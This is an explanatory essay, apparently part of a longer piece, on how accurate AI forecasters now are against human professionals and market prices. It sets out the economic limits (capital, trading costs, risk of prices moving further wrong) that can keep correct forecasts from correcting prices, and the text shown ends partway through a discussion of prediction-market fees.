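# Why correct AI forecasts might fail to move markets or institutions

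## What a correct forecast is, and how accurate AI forecasts are now

AI forecasting uses artificial intelligence to estimate how likely future events are, such as a central bank cutting interest rates in September, a candidate winning a Senate seat, or a manufacturer delivering a certain number of cars in a quarter. An AI forecaster is usually a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that uses search tools, follows a fixed research procedure, and returns a probability. In 2024 the best AI forecasters were much less accurate than skilled human forecasters, but by late 2026 the best were about as accurate.

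However, a good forecast affects the world only when somebody acts on it by making a choice they would not otherwise have made, such as buying a contract or ordering an evacuation. Whoever holds the forecast may lack capital, meaning money they can commit to a trade until it pays out. They may lack credibility, meaning reasons for others to believe a forecast they cannot check themselves. Or they may lack a mandate, meaning the recognised authority, and often the duty, to act on it. How much these gaps matter depends on how good AI forecasts are compared with the forecasts already available.

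### What makes a forecast correct

A single event can rarely prove a probability right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a merger a 70% chance of going through and a regulator blocks it, the forecast may still have been good, since three in ten such mergers should fail. A forecast is correct if it comes from a source whose forecasts, averaged over many questions, are closer to what happens than the beliefs they would replace, such as market prices or a minister's judgment.

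Forecasters use two measures, calibration and the Brier score. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, with 0 for perfect foresight and 0.25 for answering 50% to every question.

Suppose regulators review ten mergers and block three. Anna gives every deal a 30% chance of being blocked. She is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. Ben gives 60% to five deals, including the three that are blocked, and 0% to the other five. He is also perfectly calibrated, because three of his five 60% cases happened, but his score is better (lower) at (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) / 10 = 0.12. Ben knew something about which deals were in trouble, and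 calibration alone doesn't measure that knowledge. Similarly, in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus at the end of 2024, the best AI forecaster and the human professionals were both well calibrated. The humans won because they gave higher probabilities to things that happened and lower ones to things that did not.

A forecaster's edge is how much more accurate it is than the price or belief already in place. This is clearest in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of 60%. Such crowd forecasts are generally hard to improve on. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The collective forecasts broadly matched how often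 events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

Suppose the true chance of an event is 70% and the contract costs 60 cents. A buyer who knows this gains 10 cents a contract on average, before fees. The same edge looks tiny on the Brier scale. If the true chance is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from luck, which no forecaster can remove, and the second from the forecaster's own error. Here the informed forecaster's expected score is 0.21 and the market's is 0.22. Luck on individual questions easily hides a difference of 0.01, even though it is worth 10 cents a contract.

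Good Judgment is a company that sells the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared their probabilities for 16 US Senate races in November 2026 with prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market, as of the day before the vote. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat wins a still uncalled race in Alaska. Sixteen races on one night are a small sample, and the company has an interest in the result.

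On 26 October, superforecasters gave Adam Hamilton, the Democrat in the Kansas race, a 52% chance of winning, while Polymarket had him at 38%. A week later the figures were 55% and 53%. By then the forecast was almost entirely priced in, meaning the market price already reflected it, so trading on it offered almost no extra profit. Hamilton won, and anyone who had bought at 38 cents collected a dollar per share. These numbers don't show whether the superforecasters moved the price or the same news influenced both.

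### AI forecasters against professionals

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI forecasters, or "bots", compete on questions about future events. For part of each tournament, ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their record on the platform, answer the same questions. In the latest round, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

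The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave it. A deficit of 0.26 means that where the professionals gave 70%, the bots gave about 69.8%. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94 times in 100. The table compares that result with the earlier seasons. Its last column converts each score into the bots' typical probability for an event that the professionals put at 70% and that then happened.

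| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Professionals' lead statistically significant? | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 69.8% |

The gap may have widened in 2025 partly because the questions changed. Metaculus notes that its 2024 rounds had only yes/no questions, while the 2025 rounds added numeric and multiple-choice ones, on which professionals tend to lead by more. The spring 2026 round included all three types and the gap still nearly closed, which makes the improvement more impressive. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784).

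The design is strong. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring round, in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions about events due by May 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the bot team by their results on the other questions, so a bot could not earn a place through luck on the shared ones. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing what the professionals had said. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

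The tournament's questions resolve within months, so it cannot show how well AI forecasts distant events. Ninety-nine questions is also a small sample for comparing two good teams. In spring the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to +2.37, which allows a modest lead for either side. The near-tie was also achieved by a hand-picked team of bots. When Metaculus pooled all 274 bots in the summer round, the score fell to −12.08. In the individual rankings, four professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

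Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. On 20 August, they held five of the top ten places in the summer edition, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, considers this closer to an exhibition match than a strict contest. He also notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so these contests no longer compare AI with unaided humans.

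### ForecastBench and its human baseline

The most widely repeated claim of parity is based on a different test, ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It gives AI forecasters 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from time series such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which the institute takes from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

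In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, and filters the results by relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning and produces the final probability. In one-sided tests that assumed equal accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These results don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either.

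Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first AI system to do so. The institute considers this the more informative result because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions can be answered well by looking up long data series and calculating base rates. On dataset questions alone, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which includes entries after about ten days instead of the 50 required for the main leaderboard.

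The 39 superforecasters, though, forecast only once, on 21 July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since then. The institute therefore adjusts for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's score on the same question, so that forecasters are not penalized for facing hard questions. The institute warned that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the results are more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than outperforming them. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

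Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published a week after the announcement, objected that the human forecasters had last competed two years earlier, in 2024. They had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas the company's normal method depends on discussion and updating, and randomised trials by the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals. It also objected that the market questions included "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?", which can be answered in large part from a sports database. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds the human participants' complaint that if enough AI systems take the test every fortnight, one will eventually pass by luck.

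Good Judgment sells a rival product, but its criticism of the frozen baseline is sound, and the institute largely concedes it. FutureEval avoids this weakness because its professionals make new forecasts each season and talk to one another. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus for the large lead that professionals had held in every round, but that lead almost vanished in the two rounds Metaculus has published since. The two benchmarks have different flaws but similar results, so the best reading is now that AI roughly matches professionals on short-range questions. Alexander (2026) went further in November, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude lag them by only about six months.

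### AI forecasters against the price

Good Judgment also raised an objection that matters more for markets. ForecastBench's prompts include the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system can look skilful by repeating that price with small adjustments. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

ForecastBench reports accuracy on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which always forecasting 50% earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100% (Good Judgment, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*). *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that on 11 August 2026 a forecaster who submitted the price from the prompt unchanged would have scored 70.93. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored 70.93 or lower.

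ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than coin-flipping, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored even higher.

Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, two entries did significantly better: Cassi, with a Brier score 0.0220 better than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters, 0.0173 better (p = 0.017). Dominus estimated that 90 entries might have had no true difference from the market price, in which case about two of them would appear significantly better by chance.

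Dominus argues that these two should still be taken seriously because other people had singled them out weeks before the analysis. That argument is persuasive for the superforecasters, a single group who forecast once, but less so for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi because it topped the leaderboard, and the August data include the results that put it there.

In another respect the test was harder than it sounds. Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price that forecasters saw, but the scoring rule uses the price on the day the forecast was due, which is ten days newer. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the older one over 3,175 questions. A forecaster could therefore have beaten the price in its prompt and still failed. Half the market questions also had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which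 left little room for improvement. Metaculus and the RAND initiative, which the test counts as markets, pool opinions without any trading, so beating those crowds is evidence of skill but nobody could have traded on it.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) uses the same data to estimate how much information a forecast adds for someone who already knows the price. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, the leading language models added close to nothing, and larger models added no more than smaller ones. Human superforecasters added about ten times as much in the one round for which their forecasts are public. The paper is a start-up's own preprint and covers general-purpose models, so it does not rule out that a specialised system like Cassi's adds information.

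*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four AI agents (Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok) on all 104 matches of the tournament. About 24 hours before each kick-off, every agent searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and staked up to 100 virtual dollars. The paper compared these forecasts with probabilities calculated from bookmakers' odds after removing the bookmaker's margin.

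None of the agents beat the odds on the Brier score, which here sums the squared errors for all three outcomes and so runs higher than it would for a yes/no question. The market scored 0.469 and the best agent 0.471, which is effectively a tie. On log loss, another scoring rule, Grok and Claude did slightly better than the market (0.803 and 0.806 against 0.807). The similarity of the forecasts is more revealing than the scores. All four agents named the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and each agent's probabilities for the first-listed team had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's.

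The agents' bets differed far more than their forecasts did. Returns ranged from a loss of 18% for Claude to a gain of 10% for Grok. Claude cited the odds in every forecast but still bet against the favourite 58% of the time. Bets against the favourite lost money for all four agents except Grok, which placed only five. Betting $100 on the bookmakers' favourite in every match would have made $1,041, while the best agent made $650. Part of that $1,041 was luck, because favourites won more often in this one tournament than their odds implied.

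The result was similar for interest rates. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system matched the market. The system's written reasoning cited market trackers as a main input.

### Why matching people is not the same as beating the price

Market prices already reflect much of the skill of good human forecasters, who trade or publish forecasts that traders read. Traders now use AI forecasters too. An AI system can therefore match superforecasters on each question and still give traders no reason to buy or sell. For example, a 60% forecast may be excellent, but it adds no information if the contract already trades at 60 cents.

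An AI forecast that is only as accurate as the market price can still help correct it, because the two can make different mistakes. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, the market price is 60 cents and an AI forecasts 80%. Both are ten points off and have the same expected Brier score, 0.22, but their average is exactly right, and a trader who gave them equal weight would buy at 60 cents. A forecast is useful to a market when it contains information the price does not yet reflect. The high correlations in ForecastBench and at the World Cup are therefore discouraging, since an AI forecaster that copies the price cannot correct it, however well it scores against people.

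The evidence that AI forecasters match skilled people is much stronger than the evidence that they beat market prices, and matching skilled people does not show that they can beat prices. The benchmarks don't rule out that some AI forecaster can beat prices, and Cassi's result hints that one might.

Most decisions, however, have no market price to consult. A hospital manager or a local flood officer cannot look up a market forecast for next month, and usually relies on their own estimate or a colleague's. An AI forecaster that matched superforecasters could be a large improvement on those estimates. It would also be less expensive and faster than hiring superforecasters. Alexander says a team of them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and de Neufville says an AI forecaster can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

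AI's accuracy may not carry over to the questions decision-makers ask, which are often about what would happen if they chose one course over another. ForecastBench and FutureEval mostly test predictions of what will happen. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") and found them significantly worse at these. The experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but still placed AI behind the top superforecasters.

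## Why accurate forecasts should reach prices, and what stops arbitrage

If an AI forecaster has information that a market price lacks, economists have good reason to expect that the price will soon reflect it. Whoever runs the forecaster can buy what is too cheap and sell what is too expensive, and this trading, called arbitrage, pushes the price towards the forecast. One trader with enough money can correct the price and earn a profit, even if everyone else in the market disagrees with the forecast or doesn't know it exists.

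The argument depends on five premises:

1. Somebody holds a better forecast than the price.
2. A contract or security exists that pays off if the forecast is right.
3. The trade makes a profit after costs.
4. The trader has capital, and can keep it committed while the price moves the wrong way.
5. The trade is big enough to move the price.

The benchmark results make it doubtful that most AI forecasters know more than prices already reflect. Many other forecasts go untraded because no suitable contract exists or trading costs too much. A forecaster that overcomes these obstacles still needs capital, patience and a large enough trade.

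The economists Milton Friedman (1953) and Eugene Fama (1965) made the classic case that accurate forecasts should reach prices. They argued that better-informed traders bet against traders with mistaken beliefs. If the mistakes are large enough to affect prices, the people making them buy high and sell low, lose their money, and eventually leave the market. The better-informed traders grow richer and gain more influence over prices. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) sets out this argument and then disputes it.

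### Why a price cannot contain everything

If prices reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would pay to gather it and prices would have no information to reflect. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this puzzle with traders who choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Anyone can pay a fee to learn part of the risky asset's payoff in advance, but the rest is unknowable. Traders who pay the fee buy on good news and sell on bad news, so the price moves with the news. The others try to infer the news from the price, but they can't do so exactly because the supply of the asset also varies at random. A high price may be due to good news or to low supply.

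Traders keep paying the fee as long as it leaves them better off than watching the price for free. Each additional informed trader makes the price a better guide, which reduces the advantage of paying. The process stops when both groups do equally well, at what Grossman and Stiglitz call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". The price is still somewhat wrong, by just enough to repay the cost of research. In the version they solve in full, the remaining error is

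1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and the news, so that a value of 1 means the price reveals the news completely. The fee is c, traders' aversion to risk is a, and n is the variance that the news explains divided by the variance that nobody can predict. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, ρ² is about 0.89. Halving the fee raises it to about 0.95.

Cheaper AI forecasts lower the fee and more accurate ones raise n, and in this model both changes make prices more informative. This helps anyone who relies on the price but reduces the reward for having a good forecast. Grossman and Stiglitz also found that trading nearly stops when information is so cheap that almost everyone has it, because people with the same beliefs have little reason to trade. If most traders consult similar AI forecasters, a market could have accurate prices but very little trading.

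This theory explains why small errors persist when correcting them would cost more than it earns, but not why large errors persist when everyone can see them for free.

### The risk that a wrong price gets worse

De Long and colleagues offer one explanation. Their model includes "noise traders", who act on signals they wrongly believe to be informative. It has two assets that pay exactly the same dividend for ever. Anyone can exchange the first for 1 dollar at any time, so its price never changes. The second exists in a fixed quantity, and noise traders' opinions of it change unpredictably. Rational investors know that the two assets are equally valuable. However, they hold the second for only one period and must then sell it at a price that depends on the noise traders' next mood, so they demand a discount for taking that risk. If noise traders are right on average, the asset's average price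 is

1 − 2γσ² / r

where r is the dividend, γ is investors' risk aversion, and σ is the standard deviation of next period's price. With a dividend of 5%, a standard deviation of 10 cents and γ at 0.5, the second asset sells for 80 cents on average. It costs a fifth less than its equivalent although its dividends carry no risk at all.

The model also weakens Friedman's argument that mistaken traders go broke. Noise traders who are too optimistic hold more of the risky asset, and the risk they create lowers its price. They can therefore earn more on average than the rational investors who bet against them.

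These results depend on two conditions that many AI forecasts would not meet. The first is that investors may have to sell before the price recovers. Someone who pays 60 cents in full for a prediction-market contract can ignore a fall to 40 cents and wait for the event. The second is that noise traders' errors affect the whole market at once. If their errors about different assets were unrelated, investors could remove most of the risk by spreading their money across many bets. An AI forecaster with a small edge on each of several hundred unrelated questions could do the same. Arbitrage is most likely to fail for forecasts about large, slow matters, such as whether share prices in general are too high.

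### Trading with other people's money

A good forecaster who starts with $10,000 and earns 20% a year needs about 38 years to reach $10 million. Forecasters who want to move a large market sooner must use money from investors, who may withdraw it.

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models specialist traders who know what an asset is worth but invest money from clients who do not. Clients cannot follow the strategy, so they judge the specialist by recent returns. When the price moves further from the asset's value, the specialist loses money and clients withdraw their funds, even though the trade now promises a higher return.

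Suppose a fund puts 100 of its clients' money into an asset that is worth 100 but trades at 80. It holds 1.25 units, which will be worth 125 when the price reaches 100. First, though, the price falls to 65. The holding is now worth 81, and worried clients withdraw 30. To pay them, the fund has to sell 0.46 units at 65, even though the asset now offers a return of 54%, compared with 25% at the start. When the price reaches 100, the remaining 0.79 units are worth about 79. Together with the 30 already withdrawn, the clients end up with about 109 instead of 125. The fund was right about the asset's value, but the early withdrawal cost its clients about 16 of the 25 they would have gained.

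The damage depends heavily on how much clients withdraw after a loss, which in this example is 1.6 for every 1 the fund loses. Shleifer and Vishny's own example assumes only 0.2. At that rate the fund here would pay out less than 4 and its clients would end up with about 123, so the forced sale would hardly matter. In their example, the worst price for an asset worth 1 is 0.76, compared with 0.80 if the specialists could have topped their funds back up to the original amount.

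Borrowing makes the problem much worse. Suppose the fund adds 300 of borrowed money to its clients' 100 and buys 5 units at 80. If the price falls to 65, the units are worth 325, and only 25 of that belongs to the clients. If the lender requires the clients' share to be at least a quarter of the holding, the fund must sell 225 worth of the asset to repay debt. It keeps about 1.54 units and owes 75. When the price reaches 100, the clients have about 79, so they have lost about a fifth of their money even though the forecast was correct.

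Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge several objections. Clients may be slow to leave, a diversified fund will rarely lose on everything at once, and some funds can stop clients from withdrawing for a year or more. Traders with fresh money may also step in when the price falls. They reply that lock-up periods are uncommon because they can trap clients with a bad manager, that lenders often call in their loans before clients withdraw, and that traders who specialise in one market rarely have the reputation to raise money for another. They cite US bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many funds bought these shares as they fell, lost most of their money under management, and had to sell. Bank shares later did very well, but many of the funds had already closed.

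The clients in this model are reasonable, but they cannot tell whether a loss comes from bad luck or a bad manager, so funds run short of capital when clients doubt their managers' skill. Shleifer and Vishny expect new funds to suffer most, because clients trust a long record more than a short one. This puts any fund built around an AI forecaster at a disadvantage, since the model may be only months old.

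### Wrong prices that lasted

It is usually hard to prove that a price is wrong, because nobody knows the true value. The best evidence of mispricing therefore comes from pairs of securities that should have matching prices.

The oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell agreed in 1907 to run their businesses as one and share the cash in a fixed proportion, while keeping separate shares. The two share prices should therefore have stayed in a fixed ratio. De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009), in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*, found that between 1980 and 2002 the price of Royal Dutch relative to Shell ranged from 36% below the correct ratio to 20% above it, on a logarithmic scale. The average gap was 10%.

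Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, found that one of these twin shares became more expensive relative to the other when the stock market where it traded most went up. They tested explanations including currency movements, voting rights, dividend timing and taxes. Only taxes could explain any of the pattern, and only part of it.

These were among the largest and most heavily traded shares in Europe, so traders could easily buy the cheap twin and sell the expensive one, but they didn't know how long they would have to wait for the prices to converge. De Jong and colleagues tested this trade on 12 pairs of companies. Their simulated trader opened a position when the gap reached 10% and closed it when the gap narrowed to 5%, paying realistic costs and meeting margin calls, which are lenders' demands for extra security. The table shows the results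 when the trader also had to close every position by a deadline.

| Longest time allowed | Positions | Positions that lost money | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 288 | 49% | 0.43% |
| 3 months | 184 | 31% | 1.06% |
| 1 year | 127 | 9% | 1.18% |
| No limit | 112 | 0% | 1.24% |

The zero in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because a trader with no deadline closed a position only after the gap had narrowed, and the calculation left out positions that were still open at the end. The other rows show the cost of having a deadline. The gap between the two Unilever shares was about 10% in January 1980, reached 39% in August 1981, and did not narrow to 5% until May 1983. Under a stricter rule that closed positions only when the gap fell to 1%, one position stayed open for almost nine years. The returns were also more volatile than the US stock market's, by about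 a third or more, even though each trade bought one twin and sold the other.

The strongest evidence that waiting was the obstacle comes from six of the other pairs, such as the Swiss and Swedish halves of the engineering group ABB. Each pair announced between 1996 and 2000 that it would merge its shares, so traders knew the prices would almost certainly meet within a limited period. In all six cases the gap closed sharply around the announcement, leaving few profitable trades.

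A known closing date does not always prevent mispricing. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of hand-held computers, to the public. It kept 95% and planned to give those shares to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Lamont and Thaler (2003) report in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so the Palm shares due on one 3Com share were worth about $145, yet a 3Com share cost only $81.81. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities, was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total.

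The error was easy to see, and *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* wrote about it the next day. To profit from it, a trader had to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, which means borrowing Palm shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them. Few Palm shares were available to borrow, and borrowing them was very expensive. The gap lasted for months. Extra capital would not have helped, because the obstacle was the cost of the trade. The Palm case shows that even a free and certain forecast can fail to correct a price when traders cannot bet on it.

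Technology shares as a whole posed a different problem, because there was no equivalent asset to buy while selling them. Most economists now regard their rise before March 2000 as a bubble. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the quarterly holdings of 53 managers of hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds that can borrow and bet on falling prices. These managers were the investors most likely to correct the bubble, but they held a larger share of their portfolios in expensive technology stocks than the market did. Their exposure peaked in September 1999, six months before prices did.

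The funds also sold many individual stocks before they collapsed. A portfolio copying their technology holdings beat comparable stocks by about 4.5% a quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel conclude that managers knew about the bubble and profited from holding technology stocks while prices rose. This is plausible, but they call their evidence mainly descriptive. Official filings omit bets on falling prices, so the researchers inferred from the funds' returns that such bets did not offset the holdings. Of the large managers, Tiger Management had the least exposure to technology stocks, and it closed before the bubble burst.

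An accurate forecast can therefore push a price further from the right value. A trader who knows that a stock will be worth half as much in three years but will probably rise for the next six months may profit most by buying it now.

### How often prices go wrong

A defender of efficient markets can reply that economists keep telling these stories because they are unusual. Lamont (2000) surveyed the evidence in *Guilty as charged* and accepted that identical assets have matching prices in "many (perhaps most) situations". Prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price, almost always fit the price of the share. Pricing errors in US government bonds rarely exceeded a few per cent. When traders can convert one security into another, as with a single company's shares listed in two countries, de Jong and colleagues report that price gaps are typically below 1%. Even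 among the 18 carve-outs that Lamont and Thaler selected because the parent company planned to give away its remaining shares, only 6 showed a clear error like Palm's.

The famous price gaps also closed eventually. Levy and Yagil (2005), in *The informational content of article publication*, found that the price gap between Royal Dutch and Shell gradually closed, over nine years, after economists published studies of it. Traders seem to have learned from the research.

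This reply is right about securities with close substitutes but weaker for everything else, because pricing errors between pairs like Royal Dutch and Shell are the easiest to spot and among the easiest to bet against. If errors of 10% can last for years there, errors in the price of a single company, or of a whole stock market, could be larger and nobody could prove it. Even a gap that closes quickly can widen first, causing losses for traders who bet that it would close. In early August 1998, the newest 30-year US government bond yielded 0.08 percentage points less than the nearly identical one issued a year earlier. The difference was 0.22 points by the end of the year and 0.02 by March 2000. A trader who bet in August that it would shrink was right, but first had to hold the bet while the difference nearly tripled.

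Traders without much capital can get around this problem by publishing what they know. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes small investors who spend heavily on researching overvalued companies, then reveal their findings credibly. Once other investors accept the evidence, their selling brings the price down, and the original researchers profit without needing enough capital to move the price themselves. An AI forecaster could help find such evidence. A bare probability would work less well, because other investors cannot check a claim that a company has a 70% chance of failing the way they can check a document showing that a factory does not exist.

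### How much money it takes to move a price

Every buyer needs a seller, so the effect of a trade depends on how readily other investors sell when the price rises. In *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021), Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated that moving 1 dollar from bonds into US shares raises the total value of the stock market by about 5 dollars. Standard theory predicts that a purchase that contains no news should barely move the price of the whole market, because it assumes that other investors sell readily when prices rise.

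Suppose a single fund owns the whole stock market, worth 80, and 20 in bonds, and its rules require it to keep 80% of its money in shares. An outsider buys 1 of shares from it with cash. The fund now has 21 in bonds and cash, so it must hold 84 in shares. It cannot buy more, because the outsider holds the only other shares. The price must therefore rise until the fund's remaining shares are worth 84. Including the outsider's shares, the market is now worth about 85, so a purchase of 1 has raised its value by about 5. Real investors are more flexible, but many pension funds and mutual funds keep a fairly stable proportion of their money in stocks.

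If the estimate is right, both informed and uninformed traders need less money to move the market than economists once thought. Brunnermeier and Nagel note that the largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion, while all the shares on Nasdaq, the exchange where most technology companies traded, were worth over $5 trillion in 1999. If each dollar of selling lowers the market's value by five dollars, selling $20 billion of shares would have lowered Nasdaq's value by $100 billion, or 2%. At the end of 1999, all 53 managers in their study together held about $50 billion of US shares. Selling all of those shares would have lowered Nasdaq's value by 5%, in a period when the most expensive fifth of its stocks had roughly quadrupled. No single fund could have ended the bubble, and a fund that tried alone would have risked failing as Tiger did.

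Critics have reason to doubt the figure of five. Gabaix and Koijen isolate unusual purchases by large groups of investors and measure how prices respond. If some of those purchases reflected news about future profits, the news would have raised prices too, and the method would overstate the effect of the money. The effect may also fade, since high prices encourage companies to issue new shares and patient investors to sell. The figure applies least well to individual stocks, because investors can easily swap one company for a similar one. Estimates for single stocks are usually nearer $1 of market value for each dollar spent. At that rate, the 53 managers' $50 billion would have moved Nasdaq by only 1%.

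Informed buying can move a price further if other traders recognise it. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, uninformed traders treat a rising price as a sign of good news and become willing to pay more. A forecaster with a trusted record may therefore move a price with a small trade, while an unknown one must fund most of the buying needed to move it.

Correcting the price in a small market may take little money, but the profit is also small. Suppose a contract trades at 60 cents, its true value is 70 cents, and buying 10,000 contracts would push the price steadily up to 70. The trader pays an average of 65 cents, or $6,500, and can expect to receive $7,000. The trade corrects the price and earns an expected profit of $500. If the forecast cost more than $500 to produce, a trader interested only in profit would not produce it, even if the corrected price would be valuable to everyone else.

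## How AI forecasts fare as bets in prediction markets

Prediction markets lack some of the obstacles that keep traders from correcting wrong share prices, because a contract often resolves within weeks and its holder can wait until then. But most of the AI forecasters that researchers have tested in them lost money, including some about as accurate as the prices they bet against.

### How an accurate forecaster loses money

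On a single yes/no contract, a forecast closer to the truth than the price always points to the right side of the bet. If a contract costs 60 cents and has a 70% chance of paying, every forecast closer to the truth lies between 60% and 80%, so any of them would be a reason to buy. This rule can fail when a trader spreads money over many contracts.

A forecaster can be more accurate than market prices on average and still lose money. Suppose one contract costs 50 cents and has a 70% chance of paying 1 dollar, which the forecaster estimates exactly. Another costs 4 cents and has a 2% chance of paying 1 dollar, but the forecaster estimates 8%. The forecaster's mean squared error across the two is 0.0018, compared with 0.0202 for the prices. If the forecaster bets 1 dollar on each, the first bet buys 2 contracts and gains 40 cents on average. The second buys 25 contracts, which together pay 50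 cents on average, so it loses 50 cents. The forecaster loses 10 cents overall on average, because a dollar buys so many cheap contracts that a small error in their estimated probability can cause a large loss.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used this rule of 1 dollar per contract to test 23 language models on its Prophet Arena benchmark, with 1,367 events from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The best model, GPT-5, had a Brier score of 0.184 against the market's 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Its simulated bets returned 94.3 cents per dollar, and no other model did better. A bettor who adopted the market's probabilities would have got back 89.9 cents, so GPT-5 had some skill, but not enough to cover the cost of betting. Several models were more accurate than the market well before an event, but as it approached, traders absorbed the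 news faster and the market overtook them.

Two trading costs are easy to calculate. Buyers pay more than sellers receive, often by 2 to 5 cents on prediction markets. Kalshi also charges a fee on orders that execute immediately. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives this fee as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. Traders who post an offer and wait for someone to accept it pay a quarter of that. Suppose buyers pay 52 cents for a contract and sellers receive 48. A trader who correctly believes the contract is worth 53 cents can expect to gain 1 cent by buying it before the fee, but to lose about 0.75 cents after the fee.

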